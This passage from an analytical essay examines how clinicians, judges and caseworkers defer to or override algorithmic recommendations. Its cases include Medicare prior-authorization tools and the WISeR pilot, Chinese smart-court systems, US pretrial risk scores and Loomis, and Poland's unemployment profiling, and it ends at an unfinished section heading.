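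Reversal rates also differ widely between services. Insurers reversed 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA). NaviHealth denied 73% of requests for long-term care hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. The lower reversal rates don't show that these denials were sounder, for the same reason that the nursing-facility figure isn't an error rate.

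Estimating how often insurers wrongly deny requests requires a random sample of all denials, including those that nobody appealed. For a 2022 report, the HHS inspector general (HHS OIG) randomly selected 250 prior authorization denials that 15 large insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed the files, and physicians examined the medical records for some of them. HHS OIG estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. An earlier inspector general report, which JD Supra describes, found that insurers reversed about 75% of denials on appeal. The two reports cover different periods and the earlier one included payment denials, but the gap shows that the reversal rate on appeal can be a very misleading guide to the error rate among all denials.

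The 13 percent figure also doesn't measure nH Predict's error rate, because the sample covers many kinds of care and UnitedHealth started using the software a month later. To estimate how often the insurer wrongly denied care when staff used the software, independent clinicians could review a random sample of cases in which staff had seen a projection, without seeing the projection or the insurer's decision. They would need to include approvals to find out how often the insurer paid for care that patients did not need. They would also need to compare these cases with ones in which staff had worked without the software, to learn how many of the wrong denials it caused.

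### Cigna's PxDx

Cigna faces a similar lawsuit in California over PxDx, software that the plaintiffs say let its doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. Cigna denies wrongdoing. If the allegation is true, the doctors could not have read the files, so the problem was more that they signed without reading than that they gave the software's advice too much weight.

On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of 3 million members, Hoff (2026) reported for Law360. They argue that a class action is the only realistic way to handle the case, which seems plausible because few people would hire a lawyer over one denied claim.

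### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Original Medicare has rarely required doctors to get approval before providing care. That changed for some services on 1 January 2026, when the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, launched the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The six-year pilot runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers about a dozen services, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators, and skin substitutes, which doctors use to cover wounds that won't heal. In each state, a private technology company reviews the requests with the help of AI.

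A doctor can treat a patient without asking for approval first, but the technology company that reviews approval requests will then review the claim before Medicare pays it. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit agency, therefore describes doctors' participation in the pilot as largely involuntary. The contractors that process Medicare's claims still issue the denials, but they must follow the technology company's decision. GAO concluded that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies.

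The health department replied that companies join voluntarily and that the pilot does not change what Medicare covers. GAO found that the department should have submitted the pilot to Congress as a new rule, because a different reviewer, using different technology and paid differently, might reach different decisions. GAO did not decide whether the companies were denying necessary care, and said the pilot's ultimate effect on coverage was unclear.

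CMS normally pays claims contractors for the cost of their reviews, but it pays companies in the WISeR pilot a share of the spending they avert. The share can be as much as 20%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records about the pilot. A company receives nothing for a denial if the patient wins an appeal. CMS also lowers the pay of companies that score poorly on measures such as speed and accuracy, but by only 5% to 10%, according to the records that EFF obtained.

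Losing the fee on appeal reduces a company's reward for wrong denials but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a company earns $200 for denying a $1,000 treatment, and patients overturn one wrong denial in five. Five wrong denials would earn it $800, or $720 after a 10% quality penalty. To make wrong denials unprofitable, CMS would have to withhold the fee and also charge the company at least $800 for each reversal. The real incentive may be weaker, because doctors can resubmit a rejected request as often as they like, and the company earns nothing if Medicare eventually pays. CMS can also remove a company from the pilot.

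### What the required clinician adds

CMS requires a licensed clinician to make each final denial. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* doubt that this protects patients, because busy clinicians often defer to AI. The experiments on doctors make that a reasonable worry, but none of them included insurance reviewers, who have different incentives and information than treating doctors.

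HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* reports that Cohere Health, which reviews requests in Texas, says it uses its technology to automate approvals and never to deny care. That is a sensible design, but if software approves the easy requests, the clinician knows that every request she sees has failed an automated check, and she may look harder for reasons to refuse.

Figures from Texas suggest that human reviewers there do more than confirm the first result. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) cites a Washington Post analysis in which approvals rose from 62% of requests initially to 84% after human review. If these figures are right, reviewers approved more than half of the requests that had failed at first. Some of the change might instead come from doctors resubmitting requests with better documents. The national approval rate in Medicare Advantage is 92%, but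 CMS chose the WISeR services because it suspected waste, so we would expect a lower rate even from good reviewers.

The records released to EFF raise concerns about how the pilot began. Two companies denied over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. CMS expects an initial decision within 72 hours, but one request went unanswered for 83 days. In Ohio, Innovaccer told CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready.

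CMS wrote to four of the six companies between January and March about backlogs, missing letters and other problems, according to *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026). The agency told Virtix that its "denial patterns" raised questions. Two of the companies replied that a rushed start had caused the problems and that they had fixed most or all of them. The letters show poor administration, but not how many patients lost care they needed. Someone would have to review a random sample of Virtix's denials to tell whether it was preventing waste or refusing justified requests.

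### How the pilot changed the use of care

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first study of the pilot's effects in JAMA in October 2026. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in the six pilot states with the change everywhere else. If a service fell by 20% in the pilot states and by 5% elsewhere, they would attribute 15 points of the fall to the pilot and the rest to national trends. The study covered the two years before the launch and the first six months after it, and drew on a database of over 310 million patient records.

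HealthDay (2026) reported that visits for epidural steroid injections fell by 109.6 a month, or 15.0%, in the average pilot state relative to other states. Visits for the other targeted services fell by 56.3 a month, or 19.5%. The method assumes that the pilot states would have followed the national trend without the pilot. Procedures that CMS had planned to include but then left out showed no significant change, which supports this assumption.

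Neprash said that the key unanswered question is "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary." Injections fell by about 21% in the first three months and about 9% in the next three, according to Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First*, while the other services fell by 21% and then 18%. This is only weak evidence, but part of the early drop in injections may have come from delays and confusion rather than from decisions that patients did not need them.

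People can also lose care without anyone denying it. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who had been driving two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for a spinal injection. In February he made the trip only to learn that he now needed approval, and he had to return about a month later. His clinic then asked him to come in a third time to fill out a form about how he felt, and he hadn't gone. Patients who give up look the same in the data as patients whose useless treatment a reviewer has stopped.

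The study also does not isolate the effect of AI. A person with a checklist and no software might have reduced injections just as much, since any approval step takes time and discourages some requests. To separate the effect of AI from that of the approval step, CMS could assign some clinics to companies that use AI and others to reviewers who work without it, under the same coverage rules and pay. It could then compare patients' pain, function and later treatment as well as the number of procedures.

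### The case for the pilot

Original Medicare pays doctors for each service, so they have a financial reason to provide too much care. A reviewer paid a share of the savings has more reason to look for waste than one paid only for its costs. CMS cites an estimate by Medicare's payment advisers that the program spent $5.8 billion in 2022 on care with little or no benefit, according to Truthout's *The Trump Administration Is Planning to Use AI to Deny Medicare Authorizations*. Some of that care exposes patients to risk, so stopping it would help them as well as taxpayers.

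Original Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose from $509.6 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026). Supporters of the WISeR pilot point out that Medicare Advantage plans, which rely heavily on prior authorization, spent a fraction as much. An inspector general had also reported unusual billing and several cases of fraud. Given that history, reviewing records before paying for these products seems reasonable.

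But the growth came mainly from prices. The average price per service rose by 820% over those five years, while the share of patients who received skin substitutes rose by 84%. Prior authorization can prevent unnecessary treatments, but it doesn't lower the price of necessary ones. CMS separately set a national rate of about $127 per square centimetre from January 2026, compared with an average of $1,470 in 2024. It expects this rate to reduce spending on skin substitutes by nearly 90%, with or without WISeR.

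Spending on WISeR services other than skin substitutes grew by 6.6% between 2019 and 2024, less than the 9.5% growth in Medicare's overall spending on outpatient and physician services. Yet 86% of the patients who used any WISeR service in 2024 received treatment for orthopedic pain, and only 9.3% received skin substitutes. Justifying the wait for approval for people like Curry therefore requires evidence that many injections do little good, which the rapid growth in skin-substitute spending doesn't provide.

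CMS has suggested exempting doctors from review if it nearly always approves their requests. This would spare many patients the wait and let reviewers concentrate on unusual billing, although an exempt doctor could later start to overtreat. The companies would also have fewer requests to deny, so CMS would need to prevent them from deciding who is exempt.

### Rules that require a clinician to decide

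The federal government finalised a rule in April 2023 that requires Medicare Advantage plans to follow Original Medicare's coverage rules. A physician or other suitably qualified clinician must review any denial based on medical necessity. According to Generations, the rules also require algorithms to account for a patient's individual circumstances. A plan therefore can't properly end someone's care only because similar patients usually leave by day 17. CMS holds insurers responsible for their contractors' compliance, according to LeadingAge.

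California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, so insurers can't leave that decision to AI. Any AI they use must also draw on the patient's own medical history, not just data about a group. The law probably does little for Medicare Advantage patients like Lokken, because federal law overrides much state regulation of those plans, and it also overrode most of the claims in his estate's lawsuit.

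Under these laws, software may approve a request by itself but a person has to refuse it, so denying care takes more work than approving it. The override field described in the previous section instead adds work for a doctor who disagrees with the system. It makes sense to require more work for an insurer's denials, because the insurer already has a financial interest in refusing care.

The extra work may be very small, however, because a clinician can sign a decision in a second. The laws do little to control what she sees first, how many cases she must finish in an hour, or what happens to her if she keeps approving care that the software recommends ending. UnitedHealth maintains that physicians already made its decisions. By that account, a rule requiring physicians to make them would have changed nothing for Lokken.

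There is little evidence on whether the rules have reduced wrong denials. In June 2024, about five months after the federal rule took effect, insurers were still reversing 95% of the nursing-facility denials that people appealed, according to the inspector general. The rule had not fixed first reviews by then, but without comparable figures from before 2024 we can't tell whether it had improved them. AcademyHealth (2026) observes that nearly all the current reforms concern the prior authorization process, and that evidence on whether prior authorization is effective gets too little attention.

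The HHS inspector general has recommended that CMS regularly collect data on individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor that reviewed the request. The inspector general also asked CMS to address the problems in first reviews that cause so many reversals, a recommendation CMS neither clearly accepted nor rejected. If CMS also collected the software's recommendation and the time the clinician spent on each case, it could see how often clinicians disagree with a recommendation to deny. It could also have a random sample of cases reviewed to find out how often clinicians should disagree.

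## Courts: required consultation and what judges do with it

A judge who must consult a decision support system may still be free to ignore it. As with doctors, how much pressure she feels to defer depends on the consequences she faces if she disagrees.

Press reports in 2022 said that judges in China had to consult an AI system on every case and explain in writing if they rejected its advice. American pretrial laws also make judges consider a computed score, and some require them to give reasons for departing from it.

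### The 2022 reports about China

The story reached English readers through the South China Morning Post, where Chen reported in *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* that AI had a role in every verdict and that the system now connected to every working judge's desk. The Decoder, a technology news site, then made the stronger claim that a Supreme Court rule required judges to follow the AI's advice or justify their refusal in the case documents.

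The newspaper drew on *A New Pattern Framework and Innovative Practices in the Smart Court System-of-Systems* (2022), by Xu, Sun and colleagues, officials who run the system. The paper describes software that recommends legal provisions and similar past cases, helps to draft documents and checks judgments for errors. It presents the software as help that judges can use, and mentions no duty to consult it or to explain a refusal. Xu and colleagues wrote that the system can reduce judges' clerical work by more than 30%, which the newspaper inflated to a cut of over a third in judges' average workload.

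### The duty to search for similar cases

Chinese judges do have a duty to consult similar cases, which may be the source of the claim. Past judgments generally don't bind Chinese courts, so two judges can decide similar cases differently, and the Supreme People's Court wants more consistency. *Similar Judgments for Similar Cases* (Du, 2019) describes an early rule that judges must search for similar cases before making a judgment. The court hoped AI would make these searches practical.

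Guidance issued in July 2020 set narrower conditions. According to *China* (Library of Congress, 2020), a judge must search for similar cases when someone proposes sending the case to a judges' meeting or the court's adjudication committee, when the relevant legal principles are unclear, or when a court president or division head asks for a search. The requirement also covers "other relevant circumstances". *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search* (Supreme People's Court Monitor, 2020) concludes that most cases with settled law need no search.

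The judge must record in the case file how she searched and how she used the results. This record resembles the written explanation described in the press reports, but it documents her research, which she can do without AI by searching for keywords or the relevant article of a law. Someone else may do the search for her. Yuan (2022), in *How “Case Law” Works in the Chinese Courts*, describes doing such searches as a student intern, usually for a judge's assistant who checked the work before the judge saw it.

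The judge's duty depends on the kind of case her search finds. She should refer to a "guiding case", one of a small set chosen by the Supreme People's Court, unless it conflicts with later law. If a party cites a guiding case, the court must state in its judgment whether it referred to the case and why. Other past cases are only for her to consider. China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Working Procedures for the Construction and Operation* (2024) reports that the Supreme People's Court went further in May 2024 by requiring judges to search an official case database and rule in line with similar cases in it. This requirement pressures judges to conform to earlier judgments rather than to a program's recommendation.

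The main text on AI itself is the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (December 2022). Under the Opinions, AI may never replace the judge's decision, its results are "for supplemental references only", and every user may decide whether to use it and stop at any time. The Chinese text's word for "reference" is *cankao*, which the 2020 guidance also uses for ordinary past cases. Guiding cases get a stronger word, *canzhao*. On paper, then, an AI recommendation has about the same standing as an ordinary past judgment, which a judge may weigh and reject.

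The opinions came out after the press reports, so they don't rule out a stricter rule earlier in 2022. But together with the 2020 guidance, they make it very doubtful that there was a national duty to consult AI on every case. The court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated the principle in March 2026, saying that AI must keep an "assistive" role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026).

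### Warnings about unusual judgments

The same opinions encourage courts to develop software that warns of judgments that deviate from the norm, and allow supervisors as well as judges to use AI results for reference. A court could therefore use AI to check the work of a judge who declined its help.

The Blavatnik School of Government's *China* (2025), a survey of AI in criminal justice, describes a platform at the high court of Jiangsu province that predicts a sentence from the case file, compares it with the judge's, and issues a warning if the difference exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that the platform predicts 20 months and the threshold is 30%. A judge who thinks the case deserves 30 months would trigger a warning by imposing that sentence, but could avoid it by imposing 26. The platform puts the same pressure on her whether she has noticed something important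 or is simply being harsh.

Drawing on fieldwork and court documents, Luo (2026) reports in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* that judges who receive such warnings must justify the deviation to their court's leadership before they can proceed. An official at one provincial high court described the change as moving from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". Judges at a court in Jiangsu used the phrase "multiple-choice justice" to describe the result of using AI to draft whole judgments.

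This pressure seems to be partly intended. Papagianneas (2023), in *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice*, argues that China's "smart courts" are also meant to strengthen the supervision of judges. The 2022 reports were probably wrong about a national rule, but they came close to describing what some courts do. It is unclear how many courts do this, since their equipment differs and Luo doesn't count warnings or changed decisions. The Blavatnik School of Government notes that judges remain free to disregard the software's recommended sentences. A researcher could measure how often they do so by comparing their drafts before a warning with their final judgments.

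### More cases per judge in Shenzhen

Newer systems draft documents as well as make recommendations. The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court built one in 2024 using large language models adapted to legal work. It covers 85 procedures, from filing a case to drafting documents, and courts in dozens more cities will adopt it. Zheng reports in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* that the city's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than in 2024.

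Those figures come from the court that built the system and show that judges handled about 50% more cases, which isn't quite the same as working 50% faster. Assuming a judge works 2,000 hours a year, the average time per case fell from about 4 hours to 2.7, or by about 80 minutes. China Daily (2025) reported that the system cut the time to prepare a document from an hour to under five minutes. Saving 55 minutes on one document per case would explain about two-thirds of the fall, so much of the gain could come from faster paperwork. It could also come from longer hours, a larger share of simple cases, or judges reading the files less carefully.

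The court also says its judges handled 261 more cases than the average in Guangdong, the surrounding province. That puts the provincial average at 483, close to Shenzhen's 495 a year earlier. The comparison suggests something unusual happened in Shenzhen, but it doesn't isolate the AI's effect.

A drafted judgment may also encourage deference more than a score does. A judge can sign a draft she agrees with, but if she disagrees, she has to write her own reasons with 743 other cases waiting. The court could learn much more from how often judges substantially change the drafts and how often higher courts reverse the results than from the number of cases.

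### How American pretrial laws require a score

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether to release the defendant before trial and on what conditions. The judge may require money bail, which keeps defendants who can't pay in jail. Many courts give judges a risk assessment instrument, a statistical tool that scores how likely a person is to reoffend, miss court or suffer harm. One of the most common, the Public Safety Assessment, uses nine facts about the defendant's age, current charge and record, including past failures to appear in court.

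Local officials usually draw up a table that converts a score into a recommendation for the judge, such as release without conditions or release with supervision. The recommendation depends on both the predicted risk and how much risk the officials will accept.

In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider its risk assessment in bail decisions and made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges who depart from that default must give a reason. New Jersey's law, which took effect in 2017, requires the court to consider a risk assessment and to explain in the release order any departure from the recommendation.

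Like the override fields in hospitals, these rules make disagreeing more work than agreeing. But they push judges mostly towards release, because that is what the instruments recommend for most people. Without a rule, a judge's own incentives favor detention, because everyone can see the mistake if she releases someone who then commits a violent crime, while nobody can see it if she jails someone who would have returned to court and committed no crime.

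### What *State v. Loomis* allowed

Sentencing raises a harder problem, because a judge also has to consider how serious the crime was and what punishment the offender deserves. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Loomis* (2016) is the best-known ruling on whether a judge may consider a risk score at sentencing.

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report prepared for sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool, which rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because the company kept its method secret, so he couldn't check the scores. He also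 objected that the scores described groups rather than him, and that they took his sex into account.

The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may consider it when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and what conditions to impose, but the scores can't be the determining factor. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Loomis lost partly because his judge had such reasons and would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

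Any report containing the scores must also carry five warnings:

- The company doesn't disclose how it calculates them.
- They rely on group data and can't identify a particular high-risk individual.
- Nobody had validated the instrument on Wisconsin's population.
- Some studies had raised the question of whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- Its makers designed it to help corrections staff after sentencing, not to help judges choose a sentence.

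Under *Loomis*, judges may consult the score but don't have to, and they must give reasons even when they agree with it. That is a better safeguard than requiring reasons only from judges who disagree with the score. But a judge can still let the score influence her and then cite the offender's record, which is often what produced the score. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that courts may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, though an appeal court would struggle to tell from a written decision which the judge had done. The warnings about the score's flaws may not help much either, since a judge who reads them still doesn't know how far to discount it.

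### What judges did with the scores

*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) examined over a million criminal cases in Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consult a risk assessment when setting bail. The law changed how judges set bail, but pretrial release rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their earlier habits.

If judges had followed the recommendations, about 90% of defendants would have been released without money bail after the first decision, but only 29% were. Even if all of those 29% had a recommendation for release, judges departed from about two-thirds of such recommendations (61 of every 90), so the duty to give a reason evidently didn't deter them much.

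In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Alex Albright (2019) found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the recommended default for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. Selective adherence would produce this pattern, but judges may have known things about the defendants that were not in the data.

Kentucky's law took effect everywhere at once, so Stevenson had to separate its effect from other changes over time. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoids this problem by giving the court the Public Safety Assessment in a random half of cases. Imai, Jiang and colleagues found in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023) that providing the assessment had little overall effect on the court's decisions.

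New Jersey's pretrial jail population fell by about 44% between the end of 2015 and the end of 2018, but the drop can't be credited to risk scores. It began before the reform that introduced the scores took effect, and that reform also nearly abolished money bail.

Scores had more influence on felony sentencing in Virginia. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, 2024) found that after the state introduced an instrument, offenders with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores received shorter ones. Judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The paper found no robust evidence that recidivism fell, and one reason was that judges went easier on young offenders, whom the instrument rates as high-risk because young people reoffend more often. This leniency may reflect the common view that the young are less to blame for their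 crimes, rather than bad prediction. An instrument that only predicts reoffending can't take blame into account.

### Judges who follow recommendations more often

The American research institute RAND (2024) compared judges by how often they followed recommendations to release. The judges who most often followed them released more than three times as many defendants as those who least often did, and recidivism did not differ.

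The causal reading depends on how courts assign judges. If a defendant's judge depends only on who is on duty that day, judges see similar defendants on average, so differences in later results should come from the judges' decisions. Comparing released defendants with jailed ones would be far less informative, because judges try to jail the riskier ones.

The assignment of cases to judges may not be effectively random, however. A court might send serious charges to experienced judges, or one judge might work weekends, when police make different kinds of arrests. Researchers can check whether defendants' charges and records look similar across judges, but they can't compare facts that nobody recorded. Judges also differ in other ways. One who follows release recommendations might also order closer supervision, and the supervision could be what prevents new crimes.

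The comparison also depends on which defendants the researchers count. Suppose two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants, and one releases 600 while the other releases 180. If 90 of each judge's 1,000 defendants reoffend, the extra releases did not increase the number of reoffenders. If instead 15% of the people each judge released reoffend, the rates are equal, but the first judge has 90 reoffenders and the second has 27. Only a count of all 1,000 preserves the benefit of random assignment, since the people a strict judge releases are not comparable with those a lenient judge releases. Even then, researchers could find no difference despite a modest increase in reoffending if the sample is small.

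A deeper problem is that a lenient judge can follow release recommendations without reading the reports. A judge who released everybody would have a perfect record of following the recommendations. The threefold difference therefore comes partly from how following a recommendation is defined. RAND's result is useful evidence that some courts could safely release many more people, but it is much weaker evidence on whether reading the scores helps judges decide whom to release. To assess that, researchers would want to know whether the same judges also follow recommendations to detain.

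### Speed and reputation

Sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed judges and observed hearings for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024). The judges used risk scores selectively, to get through routine cases quickly and to protect their reputations when a decision might attract criticism.

The second use resembles the legal protection that doctors may get from following AI, except that judges are generally immune from lawsuits over their rulings. Their risks are bad publicity and, in many states, losing an election. A judge who released a man later arrested for murder can point out that the instrument had rated the man low-risk.

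Albright (2023), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found evidence in Kentucky's data that judges given a lenient recommendation decided borderline cases more leniently than a risk prediction alone would explain. Albright interprets this to mean that the recommendation made a visible mistake less damaging to the judge. Such deference isn't always overreliance, because here it may offset a judge's tendency to jail people to avoid blame. But it would do harm if the instrument recommended detaining people needlessly.

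Interviews can reveal motives that court records don't, but judges may describe themselves as more independent than they are. Their selective use of scores also helps explain why average effects are small. If a judge cites a score when it supports her and ignores it when it doesn't, the score will often appear in her reasons without having changed her decision.

### Should a validated instrument bind judges?

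Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, thinks judges have too much freedom to ignore good instruments. In *Just Algorithms* (2021), he argues that a properly validated instrument should determine the result in all but unusual cases. The instrument would first have to address the legal question at issue, predict well for the local population and meet standards of fairness, and defendants would have to be able to examine and challenge it. Most defendants are not dangerous, so he expects binding instruments to reduce incarceration. Letting judges adjust the results freely would bring back the inconsistency and bias that the instrument was supposed to remove.

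Some evidence suggests that algorithms can make better pretrial release decisions than judges. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, simulated release decisions in New York City and estimated that following an algorithm's ranking could cut pretrial jailing by up to 42% with no increase in crime. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could override an algorithm. When overriding it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random.

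But the other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, partly because they made better use of information it didn't have. A binding rule would stop them from using that information. A court could instead give more freedom to judges whose past overrides had worked out well, but it would then treat defendants differently depending on which judge heard their case.

The Dane County trial is a more serious problem for the proposal. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compared the judge's decisions with what the instrument alone would have recommended. The instrument did worse, mostly because it would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily. Slobogin could fairly reply that an instrument with such results shouldn't pass his test for validation, but courts would then need evidence comparing an instrument's decisions with those of their own judges, not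 just evidence that its scores are correlated with rearrest.

Fairness is harder to settle with better data. Suppose that an instrument flags people as high-risk, that 60% of those it flags in each of two groups reoffend, and that it catches 60% of the reoffenders in each. In a group of 100 where 50 reoffend, it flags 50 people, 20 of them wrongly, which is 40% of those who would not have reoffended. In a group of 100 where 40 reoffend, it flags 40 people, 16 of them wrongly, which is 27% of those who would not have reoffended. Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, proved that when reoffending rates differ, the rates of wrongful flagging must differ too, unless the instrument is perfect or the groups are no longer equal on one of the other two measures. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the recorded reoffending rates will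 differ even if both groups behave the same way.

The same arithmetic applies to judges deciding alone, so it isn't a reason to prefer them. But it means somebody has to choose which kind of unfairness to accept. With a binding instrument, legislators or court officials would make that choice openly for everyone. They would also have to decide whether youth should count in an offender's favour, as Virginia's judges apparently believed it should.

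Slobogin's proposal is aimed at judges who ignore an instrument's good advice, as many did in Kentucky. American judges also defer to instruments, especially when a score saves time or protects them from blame, but the evidence on pretrial release shows that they ignore the advice at least as often. Requiring judges to follow the instrument would end this neglect, but it would help defendants only where the instrument's recommendations are better than the decisions they replace.

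## Public agencies: scores that caseworkers must consult

Caseworkers in job offices and child-protection agencies have supervisors and caseloads, and their computers may log every time they depart from a score. American judges, by contrast, rarely have to answer to a supervisor for ignoring a risk score. When an agency requires caseworkers to consult a score, it also decides how much trouble they will have if they disagree with it.

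### Why agencies adopt scores

Agencies often adopt scores for consistency. Two caseworkers can treat the same family differently, and a score gives them the same starting point. Scores are also meant to save time by directing a small staff to the people who need them most. Poland's labour ministry used both arguments when it began scoring unemployed people in 2014. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* how the ministry contrasted the "objective" numbers with the "subjective" judgments of its staff and promised more efficient spending.

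Agencies are less likely to admit that they want protection from blame. When a child dies after several calls to a hotline, journalists and politicians ask why nobody acted, and an agency can defend itself by showing that its staff followed a tested procedure. Green (2022) argues that requiring people to oversee government algorithms lets agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm those algorithms cause. The vendor can say it only supplied advice, and the agency can blame the caseworker who made the final decision. This shows how a score can protect an agency from blame, but not that any particular agency bought one for that purpose. Internal records from before the purchase would be better evidence of motive.

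If a child's file contains the highest possible score and nobody investigated, the score also becomes evidence against the agency, much as the AI's correct flag counted against the radiologist in the mock malpractice cases. An agency can protect itself by requiring staff to act on high scores unless a supervisor approves an exception.

### Poland's profiles of unemployed people

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job offices assigned each unemployed person to one of three profiles. The statute, as quoted by Poland's constitutional court (the Trybunał Konstytucyjny), required them to do this immediately after registration. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help. The third profile covered about a third of the unemployed. These people were supposedly the furthest from finding work, and in practice they were offered very little.

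The software used 24 pieces of information. Eight came from existing records, and a counsellor entered the other 16 after an interview by choosing from fixed lists of answers. The software added up points and proposed a profile. The counsellor could accept it without comment but had to type a justification to change it. The software also displayed a reminder, highlighted in green, that it recorded every change.

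Counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles, according to 2015 ministry data cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* puts the share at just under 1 in 100, and later research put it below 4%. Since 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, ignorance of the option doesn't explain the low rate.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska attribute the reluctance partly to the justification, which took time to write and could attract the ministry's scrutiny. AlgorithmWatch also reports that staff lacked time and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for every counsellor, and by December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. Spending three minutes on a justification would have lengthened the average case by more than half.

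Most job offices did not think highly of the system. In a 2016 ministry survey of 327 offices, 44.6% said profiling did not help them direct assistance better, and another 21.4% found it hard to say (Flaszyńska 2020, *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*). About 88% thought the law allowed the wrong kinds of help for each profile. The survey recorded the views of offices, not individual counsellors, but its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that staff accepted over 99% of profiles because they trusted the computer. The high acceptance rate looks much more like institutional overreliance than automation bias.

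The advice was also poor. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that the designers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions, not to the results of their analysis. Before the launch, the ministry had decided that about 20% of people should be in the first profile, 60% in the second and 20% in the third, and it adjusted the formula to produce those shares. A person's profile therefore depended partly on how many people the ministry wanted in each group.

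Poland's Supreme Audit Office also examined the system. Flaszyńska writes that the auditors found that, in most of the job offices they inspected, unemployed people had trouble understanding some questions and the suggested answers were open to interpretation, which could lead to the wrong profile. According to AlgorithmWatch, the auditors also found that the system could discriminate. Single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to be placed in the third profile.

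### Discretion before the score appears

The 0.58% figure understates how much counsellors influenced the result, because they also decided which answers to enter. For example, homelessness was not among the 22 listed reasons why someone might struggle to take a job. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she chose "too much competition" if a homeless person's only problem was having no address, and a lack of job-seeking skills if the problem was personal hygiene. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the software calculated.

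Unemployed people could also influence the answers. The questionnaire eventually circulated online, and Flaszyńska writes that some people answered it to get the third profile, hoping the job office would then leave them alone.

American pretrial officers, who prepare the risk scores that judges see, also work around the official override. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) draws on interviews with 74 people involved in pretrial work, many of whom admitted to influencing the scores informally. In Virginia, an officer who overrides the recommendation must give the court a written justification. But the officer also decides whether the defendant counts as employed, which normally requires 20 hours of work a week. One officer said he cared whether a job structured the defendant's time, not whether the defendant paid taxes on the work.

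That is a reasonable reading of the rule, and it may produce a fairer score. But another officer might read it differently, which undermines the consistency that justified the score. A changed answer is also harder to review than an override. In Poland, the ministry advised counsellors to hide the list of answers from the unemployed person, who then could not correct a wrong choice and had no right to appeal the profile.

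The system ended for a different reason. The human rights commissioner objected in court that a ministerial regulation, rather than a law passed by parliament, set out the personal data that profiling could use. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal agreed on 6 June 2018, and profiling ended in June 2019. Job offices kept a revised version of the questionnaire as an optional aid.

### Spain's police scores for domestic violence

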